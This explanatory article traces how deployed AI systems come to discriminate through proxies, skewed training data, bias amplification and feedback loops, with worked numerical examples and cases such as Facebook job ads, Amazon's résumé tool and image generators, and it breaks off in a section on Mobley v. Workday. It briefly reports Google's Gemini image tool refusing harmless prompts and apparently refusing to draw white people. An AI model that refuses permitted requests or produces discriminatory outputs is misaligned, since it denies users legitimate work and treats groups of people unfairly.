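# How proxies and feedback loops make deployed AI systems discriminate

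## How a system can discriminate without being told to

Algorithmic discrimination happens when software makes or shapes decisions that treat some people worse than others along lines of race, sex, age, disability or a similar trait. Developers sometimes build it in on purpose, but it often results from ordinary engineering choices. Job advertising on Facebook is a well-documented case. The campaign organisation Global Witness reported in *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) that it had run real job ads there, specifying only that they go to adults who lived in a given country or had recently been there. Facebook's software then showed the ads to the users in that group it rated most likely to click. The British think tank Ekklesia reported that in the Netherlands 97 per cent of the people who saw an ad for a receptionist were women, and 79 per cent of those who saw an ad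 for a chef were men. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, was discriminating by sex. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, Meta had failed to rebut the presumption of discrimination that the tests raised.

Global Witness had not asked Meta to show the ad mainly to women, and the ruling did not depend on anyone at Meta having intended that result. The 97 per cent share of women had another cause.

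### From data to decision and back

A model here is a statistical rule that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new people. In the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) describe a loop in which engineers fit a model to data from the world, somebody acts on the model's output, and people's responses change the world that supplies the next data. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) identify six points in this process where harm can arise. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) notes that a later version of their framework adds a seventh, modelling choices that widen differences in performance.

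Discrimination can start with data collection, the first step, if the data includes too few examples of some people. Even in a random sample, a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population supplies only about 5 per cent of the examples, so the model will tend to be less reliable for its members. Complete and correct data can also lead to discrimination. Most receptionists are women, so a model trained on accurate records of who clicked on receptionist jobs in the past learns the existing division of labour. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, and better sampling does not reduce it.

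Somebody must then choose the *target variable*, the recorded quantity that engineers train the model to predict. For the Facebook ads, it was clicks. An employer presumably wants good applicants, but a platform can count millions of clicks and has no record of who would have made a good receptionist. Barocas and colleagues consider this choice especially risky because a flaw in one input among hundreds may not matter much, but a flaw in the target is certain to affect the predictions. For example, a company that defines a "good employee" by performance reviews builds its managers' prejudices into the target.

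The right remedy depends on which of these faults is present. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women and the errors fall. A colleague whose hiring model rates women low also gathers more data on women, but this doesn't help. His target variable is a score given by human assessors, and more scores from the same assessors repeat the same judgement.

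During training, the fitting procedure keeps whatever patterns help to predict the target. It has no general way to separate a pattern worth knowing (smoking goes with cancer) from a stereotype (girls like pink). Sex is a *protected attribute*, a trait on which the law forbids discrimination in certain decisions, as are race, age and disability. A cautious engineer might delete it from the data, but this tends to fail because other columns will usually contain a *proxy*, a variable that carries information about another and can stand in for it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of the age at which a person began to program. It correlates with sex, but it also bears on how experienced a programmer is, so deleting it discards information an employer has reason to want. Facebook's software may not have needed a proxy, since Meta acknowledged to the Dutch institute that data on users' sex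 can be part of the algorithm, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

A trained model produces a score, which has no effect until somebody turns it into a ranking or sets a cutoff. This step can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in outcomes. Suppose the software knows only people's sex, and predicts 21 clicks from every thousand women who see the receptionist ad and 19 from every thousand men. If it fills the available slots in order of score, women get all of them until the budget runs out. Real ad auctions are messier because rival advertisers bid for the same people. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, found that changing only an ad's budget could shift its audience from over 55 per cent men to under 45 per cent. Where a person makes the final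 decision, they can also misread the score. A judge, for example, may take a risk score to mean something its designers never intended.

The system then records people's reactions, which depend partly on what it showed them. A user may click the top search result because it seemed the most relevant or because it was at the top. Training on such records creates a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs change the data or the people that its later outputs are based on. In the receptionist case, men who never see the ad cannot click on it, so the platform keeps collecting plenty of evidence about women but almost none that could correct a low estimate for men. A loop can also form without retraining, when an output changes what people do. Barocas and colleagues suggest that a website that publishes a low forecast for a house price may put buyers off and so help cause the low price.

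### Kinds of harm and their legal names

A man who is never shown a job ad loses the chance to apply. Barocas and colleagues, following a talk by the researcher Kate Crawford, call this an allocative harm, which occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource from a group, such as loans, jobs, hospital care or bail. A representational harm occurs when a system's output demeans a group or repeats a stereotype about it, even if no one is refused anything. For example, when translation software turned Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun into English, it chose "he" or "she" to match the stereotype of the occupation.

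One output can cause both allocative harm, by denying people opportunities, and representational harm, by demeaning them. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for Black-sounding names were much more likely to bring up ads for arrest records than searches for white-sounding names. If a lender sees such an ad and turns the applicant down, Suresh and Guttag observe, the harm is allocative. Even if no lender sees it, the ad is still insulting. Most mathematical definitions of fairness deal only with allocation, which is easier to count, so they don't help much in deciding how many women an image search for "CEO" should show. Women held 5 per cent of the chief executive posts at Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so results that matched that share would show almost only men. Google chose to show a higher share of women.

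Discrimination law is mainly about allocation, and it separates cases by how the harm arose. US lawyers usually treat intentional discrimination as disparate treatment, which *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) defines as treating someone less favourably than similarly situated people because of a protected attribute. In an alleged example that surfaced in France in October 2026, former employees accused an Alsatian start-up of building recruitment software to screen out women, older people and people of African origin. The company denies the accusation, Boursorama reported in *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026).

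*Disparate impact* is the US term for a neutral rule that burdens one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. *Indirect discrimination* means much the same in Europe. Neither requires intent. The Dutch institute found indirect discrimination in Meta's job ads. So did the French rights watchdog in October 2025, in a ruling that Meta rejected, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

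Disability fits these categories less well. Under US law, an employer can be at fault because a test screened out one disabled applicant who needed an adjustment. Schwartz and colleagues warn that comparing group averages may miss this completely.

### Unequal results from an accurate model

The phrase "without sufficient justification" is there for a reason. Groups can fare differently under a model that makes no mistakes.

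Suppose a company uses a model to shortlist job applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The target variable is a good performance review after two years, which 60 of the A applicants and 40 of the B applicants would earn. The groups' *base rates*, the shares of each group that have the property the model predicts, are therefore 60% and 40%. A flawless model shortlists those 60 and those 40. Its prediction is correct for every applicant, and it may have no information about who belongs to which group, yet it picks A applicants at one and a half times the rate of B applicants. US enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is two-thirds, so the model fails the test. That would not settle a lawsuit, since a court also considers whether the employer could justify or avoid the gap.

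Real models make errors, so suppose this one shortlists 90 per cent of the good applicants in each group and, wrongly, 10 per cent of the rest. From A, with 60 good applicants and 40 others, it shortlists 54 and 4, a total of 58. From B, with 40 good applicants and 60 others, it shortlists 36 and 6, a total of 42. In general, if a model accepts a share *t* of the people who have the property and a share *f* of those who lack it, the gap between the two selection rates is (*t* − *f*) × (the gap between the base rates). Here that is 0.8 × 20, or 16 percentage points. A model is only useful if *t* is larger than *f*, so a useful model with the same error rates in both groups has to produce a gap whenever the base rates differ.

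The error rates in these figures are equal, but a place on the shortlist is weaker evidence of being good for B applicants than for A applicants. Of the 58 people shortlisted from A, 93 per cent are good, compared with 86 per cent of the 42 from B. The company could move the cutoffs until a place was equally strong evidence for both groups, but then the error rates would differ. Barocas and colleagues state the general result that if a model's scores match the frequencies in the data, its error rates will differ between groups with different base rates, unless its predictions are perfect.

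Whether the 16-point gap is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. On one view it cannot be unfair, because the model applied the same rule to everybody and never looked at group membership. The model also satisfies equality of opportunity, which requires that good applicants have the same chance whatever their group, since it selected 90 per cent of them in each. It fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. But if the base rates are real, parity can mean choosing worse applicants. Had the flawless model's 100 places been split equally between the groups, the company would have turned away ten A applicants who would have done well and taken ten B applicants who would not. *Into the Unknown* (2026) makes the same point about advertising, where equal delivery to groups that respond at different rates reduces performance even with a perfectly accurate classifier.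 Under another family of definitions, a decision is unfair if group membership influences it by any causal route. Suresh and Guttag doubt that one criterion could suit every use. They argue that ignoring sex makes sense in hiring but may be wrong in medicine, where sex can help explain a patient's symptoms.

All of these positions can take the 60 and the 40 at face value, which is their weakness. Suppose instead that 60 applicants in each group would do the job well, but managers give bad reviews to one in three of the good B employees. The records again show 60 and 40, and the model again makes no errors when tested against them, but this time it rejects 20 B applicants who would have done well. An analyst cannot tell from the review scores alone which explanation is true. Barocas and colleagues add other possible explanations, such as a workplace that is hostile to one group or unequal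 schooling years before anyone applied, and stress that distinguishing between them takes causal reasoning.

A gap in outcomes justifies an investigation but isn't enough to show that a system discriminates. Accuracy is a limited defence, because the company measures it against the target variable, which may itself be at fault. Facebook's reply to an earlier round of tests in Britain, which Global Witness published, was that the system tries to serve people the ads that will interest them most. This is in effect an appeal to base rates. Even if fewer men do click on ads for receptionist jobs, that would justify a skewed audience only if predicted clicks were an acceptable way to decide who hears about a vacancy. Researchers can sometimes design a test to rule out an innocent explanation, as *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) did by comparing ads for jobs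 that required the same qualifications.

### Origins of the idea

Much of this predates modern machine learning. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems by its source. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, and emergent bias appears only once people use the system in a particular setting. Emergent bias includes cases where a system is unobjectionable at release and becomes unfair later.

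Barocas and colleagues recount that papers on demographic disparities in classification began to appear regularly in 2008, mostly from data mining researchers in Europe. A workshop founded in 2014 gave the subject its own research community. In 2016 Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst published "Big Data's Disparate Impact", a law review article on the choice of target variable, the training data and the proxies, and on what US employment discrimination law could do about each. They were not hopeful, because an employer can defend a practice with unequal effects as a business necessity if it predicts job performance, and hiring models are built to predict it.

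## Skewed training data

Training data can leave people out, record past discrimination accurately, or record some groups less accurately than others. People often call all three "biased data", but the effects on a model differ. A model makes more mistakes about people who are missing from its data. If the data records past discrimination, the model's predictions favour the same people that past decisions favoured. Less accurate records of some groups can lead to either result.

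### People missing from the data

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both of them Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. Critics blamed a shortage of dark-skinned faces in the training pictures, although Google never published the data. Later tests suggest that the company simply blocked the word. *Wired* found in 2018 that searching the app for "gorilla", "chimp" or "monkey" returned no results, and the *New York Times* found in 2023 that it still did not label gorillas.

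Training data can under-represent groups of people for ordinary reasons. Suresh and Guttag mention data gathered through smartphone apps, which includes too few older and poorer people because they are less likely to own smartphones. About 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard set of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. Software trained on it was worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan than in pictures from North America or Western Europe.

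Engineers usually train a model to make its average error as small as possible, and a small group has little weight in an average. Suppose a group makes up 5 per cent of the data and the model is wrong about 40 per cent of its members. Those mistakes add 0.05 × 40, or 2 percentage points, to the total error rate. If the model is wrong about 5 per cent of everybody else, the total is 6.75 per cent, which looks respectable. The same weights apply during training, so halving the small group's error rate, from 40 per cent to 20, lowers the total by one point, as much as cutting the majority's from 5 per cent to just under 4. When a pattern makes the model more accurate for one group and less accurate for the other, training tends to produce a model that fits the majority.

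Having few examples of a group can make a model less accurate for that group even without such a conflict. Random error in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so if the small group has 5,000 examples and the majority has 95,000, separate estimates for the small group are about 4.4 times as noisy as those for the majority. Applying one pattern to everybody can also fail. For example, levels of HbA1c, a blood measure doctors use to monitor diabetes, differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex, and Suresh and Guttag doubt that a single model of diabetes complications would be the best one for any group.

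Test data can have the same gap, and then nobody notices the errors. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classified people's sex from photographs. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4 and 4.4 per cent of the images in two common benchmarks for such software. In the second, a 34.7 per cent error rate for this group would have added only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

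*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) reports that the companies updated their systems after the audit and substantially reduced the gaps. In a 2019 retest, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three companies named in the original audit. Amazon's system, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women. Also in 2019, the US standards agency NIST tested face recognition, the related task of matching a face to an identity, and found that rates of false matches differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude.

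### Accurate records of past discrimination

Amazon began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Reuters reported in October 2018 that engineers had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers neutralised those terms but could not rule out that the software might still sort by sex in some other way. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, though Reuters reported in 2018 that a new team was making another attempt. Amazon said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Outsiders could not retest the software because it never left the company.

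A shortage of women in the data could explain unreliable ratings of women, but not so easily a penalty for the word "women's". A record of past preferences could. Suppose that recruiters used to hire 10 per cent of male applicants and 6 per cent of equally good female ones. A model trained to predict hiring will learn, correctly, that a woman's résumé is less likely to succeed. With ten times as many records it will estimate the same four-point gap more precisely. (Reuters did not report exactly what Amazon's model predicted, so this is a likely account of the case and not an established one.)

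Austria's public employment service scored jobseekers on their employment prospects. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, notes that the scores were systematically lower for women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. The scores may have accurately predicted how employers would treat these jobseekers, but that would not justify withholding help from them.

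Image and text models learn from the web, a much less orderly record. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent sex and ethnicity of almost 200 million people in a widely used collection of captioned web pictures. Among pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, the share showing people who looked Middle Eastern was 206 per cent higher than in the whole collection. The share was 51 per cent higher for people who looked Black and 22 per cent lower for people who looked white. What people choose to publish is a poor guide to who commits crimes, but it is the only evidence available to a model trained on these captions.

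### Records that are less accurate for some groups

Suppose a factory's day and night shifts each produce ten faulty parts per thousand. Managers inspect everything the day shift makes but only half of what the night shift makes, so they record ten faults per thousand for the day shift and five for the night shift. A model trained on these records will rate day workers as twice as careless. Like Amazon's model, it favours one group, but the workers' past behaviour gives no basis even for that preference.

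Medical records have the same weakness. Suresh and Guttag point out that doctors more often miss or mistake a diagnosis in women when self-reported pain is one of the symptoms. A model trained on recorded diagnoses would tend to miss the same women, and a test against those records would count its answers as correct. (Using past medical costs to measure how ill people are causes a similar problem.)

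When a model's inputs include poor-quality records, the model makes errors. Suppose a lender has full payment histories for one group and patchy ones for another. Careful and careless borrowers in the second group look much alike in the data, so the model gives both a score near the group's average. The lender then rejects the careful borrower and may approve the careless one. Baumann cites automated video interviews whose personality ratings changed with the applicant's eyewear or the background. Ratings that depend on the room behind an applicant are unlikely to be equally accurate for rich and poor applicants.

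### Output more lopsided than the data

A model can also exaggerate the imbalance in its data, which researchers call bias amplification. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured it in software that identifies the activity in a photograph and who is doing it. Women were 67 per cent of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84 per cent in the software's descriptions of new ones. For "tuning", the share of men rose from 88 to 100 per cent. The imbalance grew by an average of 5 percentage points across all activities, and by 7.2 points for those where one sex already had at least 70 per cent.

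The software amplifies the skew in its training data because it must give a single best answer for each picture. Suppose 67 per cent of the people in pictures of cooking are women, and half the pictures show the person clearly. The model labels the clear pictures correctly, so 67 per cent of its answers there are "woman". On the unclear ones, it is most accurate if it always answers "woman", which is right 67 per cent of the time. Answering "man" for a random third of them would match the data but would be right only 56 per cent of the time. The most accurate policy therefore labels 83.5 per cent of all the people as women. Zhao and colleagues added a constraint that kept the answers as a whole close to the training proportions, which cut the average amplification by 40.5 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy.

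Image generators draw at random from the patterns they have learned, so in principle they could show women in the same proportion as their training data. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared pictures of 62 occupations made by Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, with the pictures it was trained on. The gender imbalance was on average 12.57 percentage points larger in the generated pictures.

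Much of the gap came from the captions. People tend to mention sex when it is unexpected: 68 per cent of the captions for female mechanics did so, but only 30 per cent of those for male mechanics. A prompt that just says "mechanic" therefore resembles the captions that leave out sex, and those mostly accompany pictures of men. When the researchers compared the output only with training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts and left out sex, the gap fell to 4.35 points. When they used the original captions as prompts, it fell to 0.68. The model had therefore mostly reproduced its data, but users who type only the name of an occupation still get skewed pictures.

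Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, studied image generators that take no prompts. They trained the generators on labelled photographs of celebrities and clothes, and found that the frequency of clear-cut attributes shifted by less than one percentage point on average between the training data and the output. Most of these attributes were visual features such as colour and texture, so the result provides little direct evidence about sex or race. It does suggest looking for amplification in how generators follow prompts.

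Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step, the software compares the model's output with and without the prompt, then pushes the picture further in the direction of the difference. A setting called the guidance scale, *w*, controls the size of this push. In the idealised mathematics, the chance of a picture is proportional to *p*(picture) × *p*(prompt | picture)^*w*. Suppose a model draws men and women equally often without a prompt, but draws three male engineers for every female one when asked for an engineer at *w* = 1. The odds become 9 to 1 at *w* = 2 and 27 to 1 at *w* = 3.

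Real models show the same effect, though less regularly. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, compared low and high guidance in FLUX.2, a recent image generator, for 25 occupations and four prompt wordings. Stronger guidance exaggerated the majority in 96 per cent of cases where men hold most of the real jobs, but in only 40 per cent of cases where women do. They traced the difference to the pictures the model draws without a prompt, which show women more often than men. Guidance pushes away from that starting point, towards men. When they shifted the starting point towards men, the asymmetry shrank. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) also found that changing the sampling settings can reduce a model's bias without retraining.

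### Gemini's overcorrection

A company can also adjust a generator to show a wider range of people. Google did so with the image feature it added to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Users soon got pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) reported that the feature also appeared to refuse to draw white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reported on 22 February that Google had paused the tool.

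The next day Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google's users live all over the world and that someone who asks for football players probably wants more than one ethnicity. Google had therefore tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

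On this account, the aim was reasonable for prompts that leave open who the people are, but wrong for prompts that make this clear, such as a request for German soldiers in 1943. Raghavan did not describe how the tuning worked. In August 2024, Google began letting users generate pictures of people again with a newer model, starting with paying subscribers.

### Skew in current models

In early 2026, Balestrio gave four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", to a later Google model, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, and to OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and collected 3,200 pictures. More than 96 per cent of each model's pictures showed people who looked white. Gemini depicted women more often, and GPT depicted men more often. Balestrio used the developer interfaces, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

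The direction of the skew varies among open models too. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested six of them on hospital jobs and found that Qwen-Image drew men almost regardless of the wording, while FLUX.1-dev drew mostly women in most roles. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) examined 134 pictures from Midjourney, a commercial generator, of workers whose sex the prompt did not specify, and found that 73.9 per cent showed a man. The share was 82.1 per cent when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7 per cent when it described the work.

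Newer versions do not reliably improve either. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. From the oldest version to the newest, men made up 77.0, 77.3, 81.0 and 70.1 per cent of the people shown. Women hold 48 per cent of US jobs in science but appeared in only 1 to 18 per cent of the pictures of scientists. The US workforce is a debatable benchmark for software used worldwide, but 1 per cent is too low by any plausible benchmark.

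Chatbots similarly understate the variety within groups when they invent people. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1.5 million fictional workers in 41 occupations from four language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5. The workers in each occupation tended towards one dominant type. For example, almost all the housekeepers were Hispanic, and Black workers were nearly absent from many occupations.

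### Whether more or better-balanced data is enough

More data helps when people are missing from the dataset and the existing records are sound, as with the smile detector described earlier. It does not correct distorted records or undo past unfair decisions.

Making a dataset larger can itself increase bias. Girrbach and colleagues cite two comparisons of LAION-400M with a later dataset of two billion images, both of which found more bias with the larger dataset. In one, models trained on the larger dataset were more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals.

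Changing what the data contains is more promising. In their LAION audit, Girrbach and colleagues counted how often men and women appeared with each of more than 2,000 words for social roles. A linear fit to those counts explained 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in gender bias across words in models trained on LAION or similar data. This is a correlation, but it gives some reason to expect evening out the counts would remove much of the skew. The rest may come from indirect associations between words, or from amplification.

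A balanced model also may not stay balanced in use. Kim and colleagues varied the guidance scale in versions of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had modified to draw men and women more equally. The share of women in the images shifted by 13 or 19 percentage points, depending on the modification method. Adjusting the guidance itself roughly halved those shifts.

Some groups may have too little material to rebalance. Girrbach and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis for race but got no clear answer because, even in hundreds of millions of pictures, people who were not white appeared too rarely with the words the researchers were testing.

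## Input variables that stand in for race, sex or age

Rebalancing a dataset by race or sex requires a record of each person's group, but many companies keep that record from the model, a practice known as blindness. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes blindness as the norm for race in the United States, where equality law discourages decisions that refer to race openly. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, notes that few researchers favour blindness, because a model can in effect recreate the missing attribute from the remaining columns.

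### How other columns reveal a person's group

Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, living in two postcodes. North has 400 people from A and 100 from B, and South has the reverse. If the lender approves everybody in North and nobody in South, it accepts 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, even though it has no record of anyone's group and treats everyone in the same postcode alike. The gap is 60 percentage points, compared with 100 if the lender openly accepted everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

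A model can learn such a rule even if postcodes played no part in any past decision. Suppose it learns from loan officers who approved 70 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B, regardless of address. The approval rate in North is then 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40, or 64 per cent, and in South it is 46 per cent. Without the group column, postcode still helps to predict the officers' decisions, so the model uses it. If the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of approval is above 50 per cent, it accepts all of North and none of South. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grows from 30 points under the officers to 60 under the blind model.

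The lender could delete postcodes too, but several weaker signals together can still indicate an applicant's group. Suppose an applicant is equally likely to come from group A or group B, and three traits, such as having a particular hobby or favourite band, are each three times as common in A as in B. (Tschantz mentions musical tastes as a possible proxy for race.) If the applicant has one of these traits, the odds that they belong to A rise from even to 3 to 1. Two traits raise the odds to 9 to 1, and three raise them to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 per cent.

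This multiplication assumes that the facts are independent within each group. If everyone who has the hobby also likes the band, knowing that someone likes the band adds no information. Few people will also match all three facts. If each fact is true of 30 per cent of A and 10 per cent of B, all three are true of only 2.7 per cent of A. But companies often hold far more than three facts about each person. Eighteen independent facts, each only 1.2 times as common in A, would together give odds of almost 27 to 1.

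When a dataset's column for race, sex or age is deleted, other columns may still contain the same information, which researchers call *redundant encoding*. A model can use that information without first inferring anyone's group. Many models add up weighted inputs, and small weights on many inputs can have much the same effect as one large weight on group membership. Chatbots can pick up similar clues from names and dialect.

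*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* cites legal scholars who found that online purchases, location data or membership of an online group may be more closely correlated with race than postcode, income and criminal history are. An engineer who removes only the obvious proxies could therefore delete several useful columns and leave the strongest proxies in place.

### Definitions of proxy discrimination

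There is little agreement on what counts as a proxy, which makes proxies hard to ban. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, US courts have treated location and ancestry as proxies for race but have declined to do the same for hairstyles closely associated with race. Computer scientists have no agreed definition either.

The hard cases are variables that are both proxies and relevant to the decision, such as the age at which an applicant began to program in the earlier example. The main definitions differ in how they treat such variables.

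The simplest definition of a proxy is any variable that correlates with a protected attribute. Starting age meets this definition, but so do many other details on a typical CV. Tschantz warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse many features that have little general association with the attribute. Whether a variable counts as a proxy also depends on which people the auditor includes, because a correlation could be absent across Georgia as a whole but strong in Atlanta. A variable can also meet this definition even if the model ignores it.

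Other definitions add a causal requirement. Datta and colleagues (2017), as Tschantz classifies their work, require the variable both to influence the model's output and to correlate with the protected attribute. The variable must help to predict the attribute, and the attribute must help to predict the variable. Starting age meets the test if it is linked strongly enough with sex and the employer's model relies on it. An engineer with access to the model can check for that reliance by changing only an applicant's starting age and seeing whether the output changes. Whether starting age is relevant to the job makes no difference to the test.

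Kilbertus and colleagues, whom Tschantz discusses, count a variable as a proxy if the attribute is among its causes. If parents buy computers for sons earlier than for daughters, then sex affects starting age, and a model that relies on starting age carries that effect into its output. Checking for such a cause is harder than checking whether the variable influences the output, because it requires evidence about childhoods as well as access to the software.

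According to the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020), proxy discrimination occurs when a variable is useful to a model because of its link to a protected trait. For example, a model might predict good reviews from the age at which someone started programming. This is proxy discrimination if the prediction works because managers favour men and most early starters are men. It is not proxy discrimination if the prediction works only because early starters are better programmers, even though women will score lower on average.

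This last definition comes closest to what people usually object to, and it is the only one under which a variable's relevance can count in its favour. It is also hard to apply, since both explanations will often be partly true. Tschantz treats being a proxy as a matter of degree and, without choosing one definition, concludes that the term covers several related concerns.

### What happens when a model lacks the attribute

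Separating the two explanations requires data on the protected trait, which a blind model lacks. Suppose an employer has 500 male and 500 female programmers, and 60 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women started programming before they were 15. Early starters get 10 points more in performance reviews because they are better at the job. Managers also give men 10 points more than equally good women.

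A model trained on both sex and starting age can separate their effects. Without the column for sex, it assigns 14.2 points to an early start. The extra 4.2 points come from the managers' favouritism towards men, which is worth 10 points to each man. Men are 75 per cent of early starters but only 33 per cent of late starters, a difference of about 42 percentage points, so early starters receive an average of 4.2 points more from this favouritism. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When a model lacks something that affects the outcome, the inputs correlated with it absorb part of its effect. By Prince and Schwarcz's definition, 10 of the 14.2 points are legitimate and 4.2 are proxy discrimination.

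| How the employer builds the model | Points for an early start | Points for being a man | Average gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses sex and starting age | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Deletes sex | 14.2 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Trains with sex, then scores everyone as if they were the same sex | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Deletes sex and starting age | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding applicants' sex from the model cuts the gap from 14 points to 5.7. But this model has only one proxy for sex, and with enough others to reveal an applicant's sex, the gap would rise back towards 14 points.

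Training with the attribute and then neutralising it works better, at least when the model can cleanly separate the attribute's effect from those of its proxies. Not every method does this. Tschantz gives the example of ridge regression, a common technique that tends to spread weight across all the correlated inputs, so it can still use a proxy because of its link to the attribute, even when the attribute itself is available.

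Deleting both columns closes the gap, but then the model gives everyone the same score. Suppose 1,000 similar people apply for 400 jobs. With starting age, the employer can choose the 400 early starters. Without it, the employer has to choose at random and would get only about 160 of them. Women would get about 200 of the jobs instead of 100, which the employer may think worth the loss of accuracy. The 100 women who started early would do worse, because their chance of getting a job would fall from certainty to 40 per cent.

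Deleting a proxy can also harm people it is meant to protect. Suppose a hiring model has one column for gaps in employment and another that records whether the gap was parental leave. Among past recruits with a gap, 80 per cent of those returning from parental leave did well in the job, compared with 50 per cent of the rest. An engineer deletes the parental leave column because it is closely correlated with sex. If the two kinds of gap are equally common, the model now predicts a 65 per cent chance of success for everyone with a gap. An employer that requires 70 per cent would have accepted the returning parents, most of them women, but now rejects them.

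### Using the attribute openly

These examples are the main argument for letting engineers use protected attributes. Even a company that keeps sex out of its model needs to know applicants' sex to find out whether results differ between men and women. It can go further by using the attribute in training and neutralising it afterwards, as in the table, so that applicants with identical records still get identical scores, whatever their sex.

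A more controversial step is to use the attribute when scoring people. In the earlier shortlisting example, managers gave bad reviews to one in three good employees from group B, so the group's 60 good applicants looked like 40. An employer that knew this could divide the success rate predicted for B by two-thirds, which would bring the 40 back to 60. It would then score applicants from B higher than others with the same record, on the grounds that the record understates how good B's applicants are. To do this, it would have to know who belongs to B.

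The correction also depends on the size of the managers' bias, which the records do not show. If the managers had really marked down one in six, the true figure would be 48, and the correction would favour group B by 12 applicants.

US law is a further obstacle. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that, under the prevailing colour-blind approach, the law treats considering race to repair an injustice the same as considering it out of hostility. An employer that adjusts scores by race therefore risks a claim of intentional discrimination, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 specifically forbids adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. Collecting data on race is also awkward, because applicants may reasonably wonder why an employer wants it.

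The article also raises a deeper objection to methods that promise to remove the effects of race from a model's inputs. Officials have historically used proxies for race to decide what race a person was, yet these methods treat race and its proxies as separate. When Bhagat Singh Thind, a US army veteran, sought citizenship under a law that admitted "white persons", an appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether a high-caste Hindu "of full Indian blood", born in Amritsar, was white. The Court decided that he was not. If caste, ancestry, religion and birthplace helped to define race, removing the effects of race from them does not make them neutral.

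This is a good reason not to call a purged model colour-blind, but a weaker reason not to use one, since an employer that cuts the gap from 5.7 points to 4 has still removed some of the managers' favouritism. Somebody must then decide whether the remaining 4 points are acceptable. They reflect a real difference in experience, but that difference may go back to who got a computer as a child. The article raises the same difficulty for those who would judge a model by its results instead of its inputs, because they must also decide how much difference to allow.

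### *Mobley v. Workday*

Many of the alleged proxies in a lawsuit now before a federal court in California are of this mixed kind. The defendant, Workday, sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform, was qualified for all of them and got none. The court's July order in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) recounts his allegation that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) cites a projection that Workday would screen 266 million applications in 2023.

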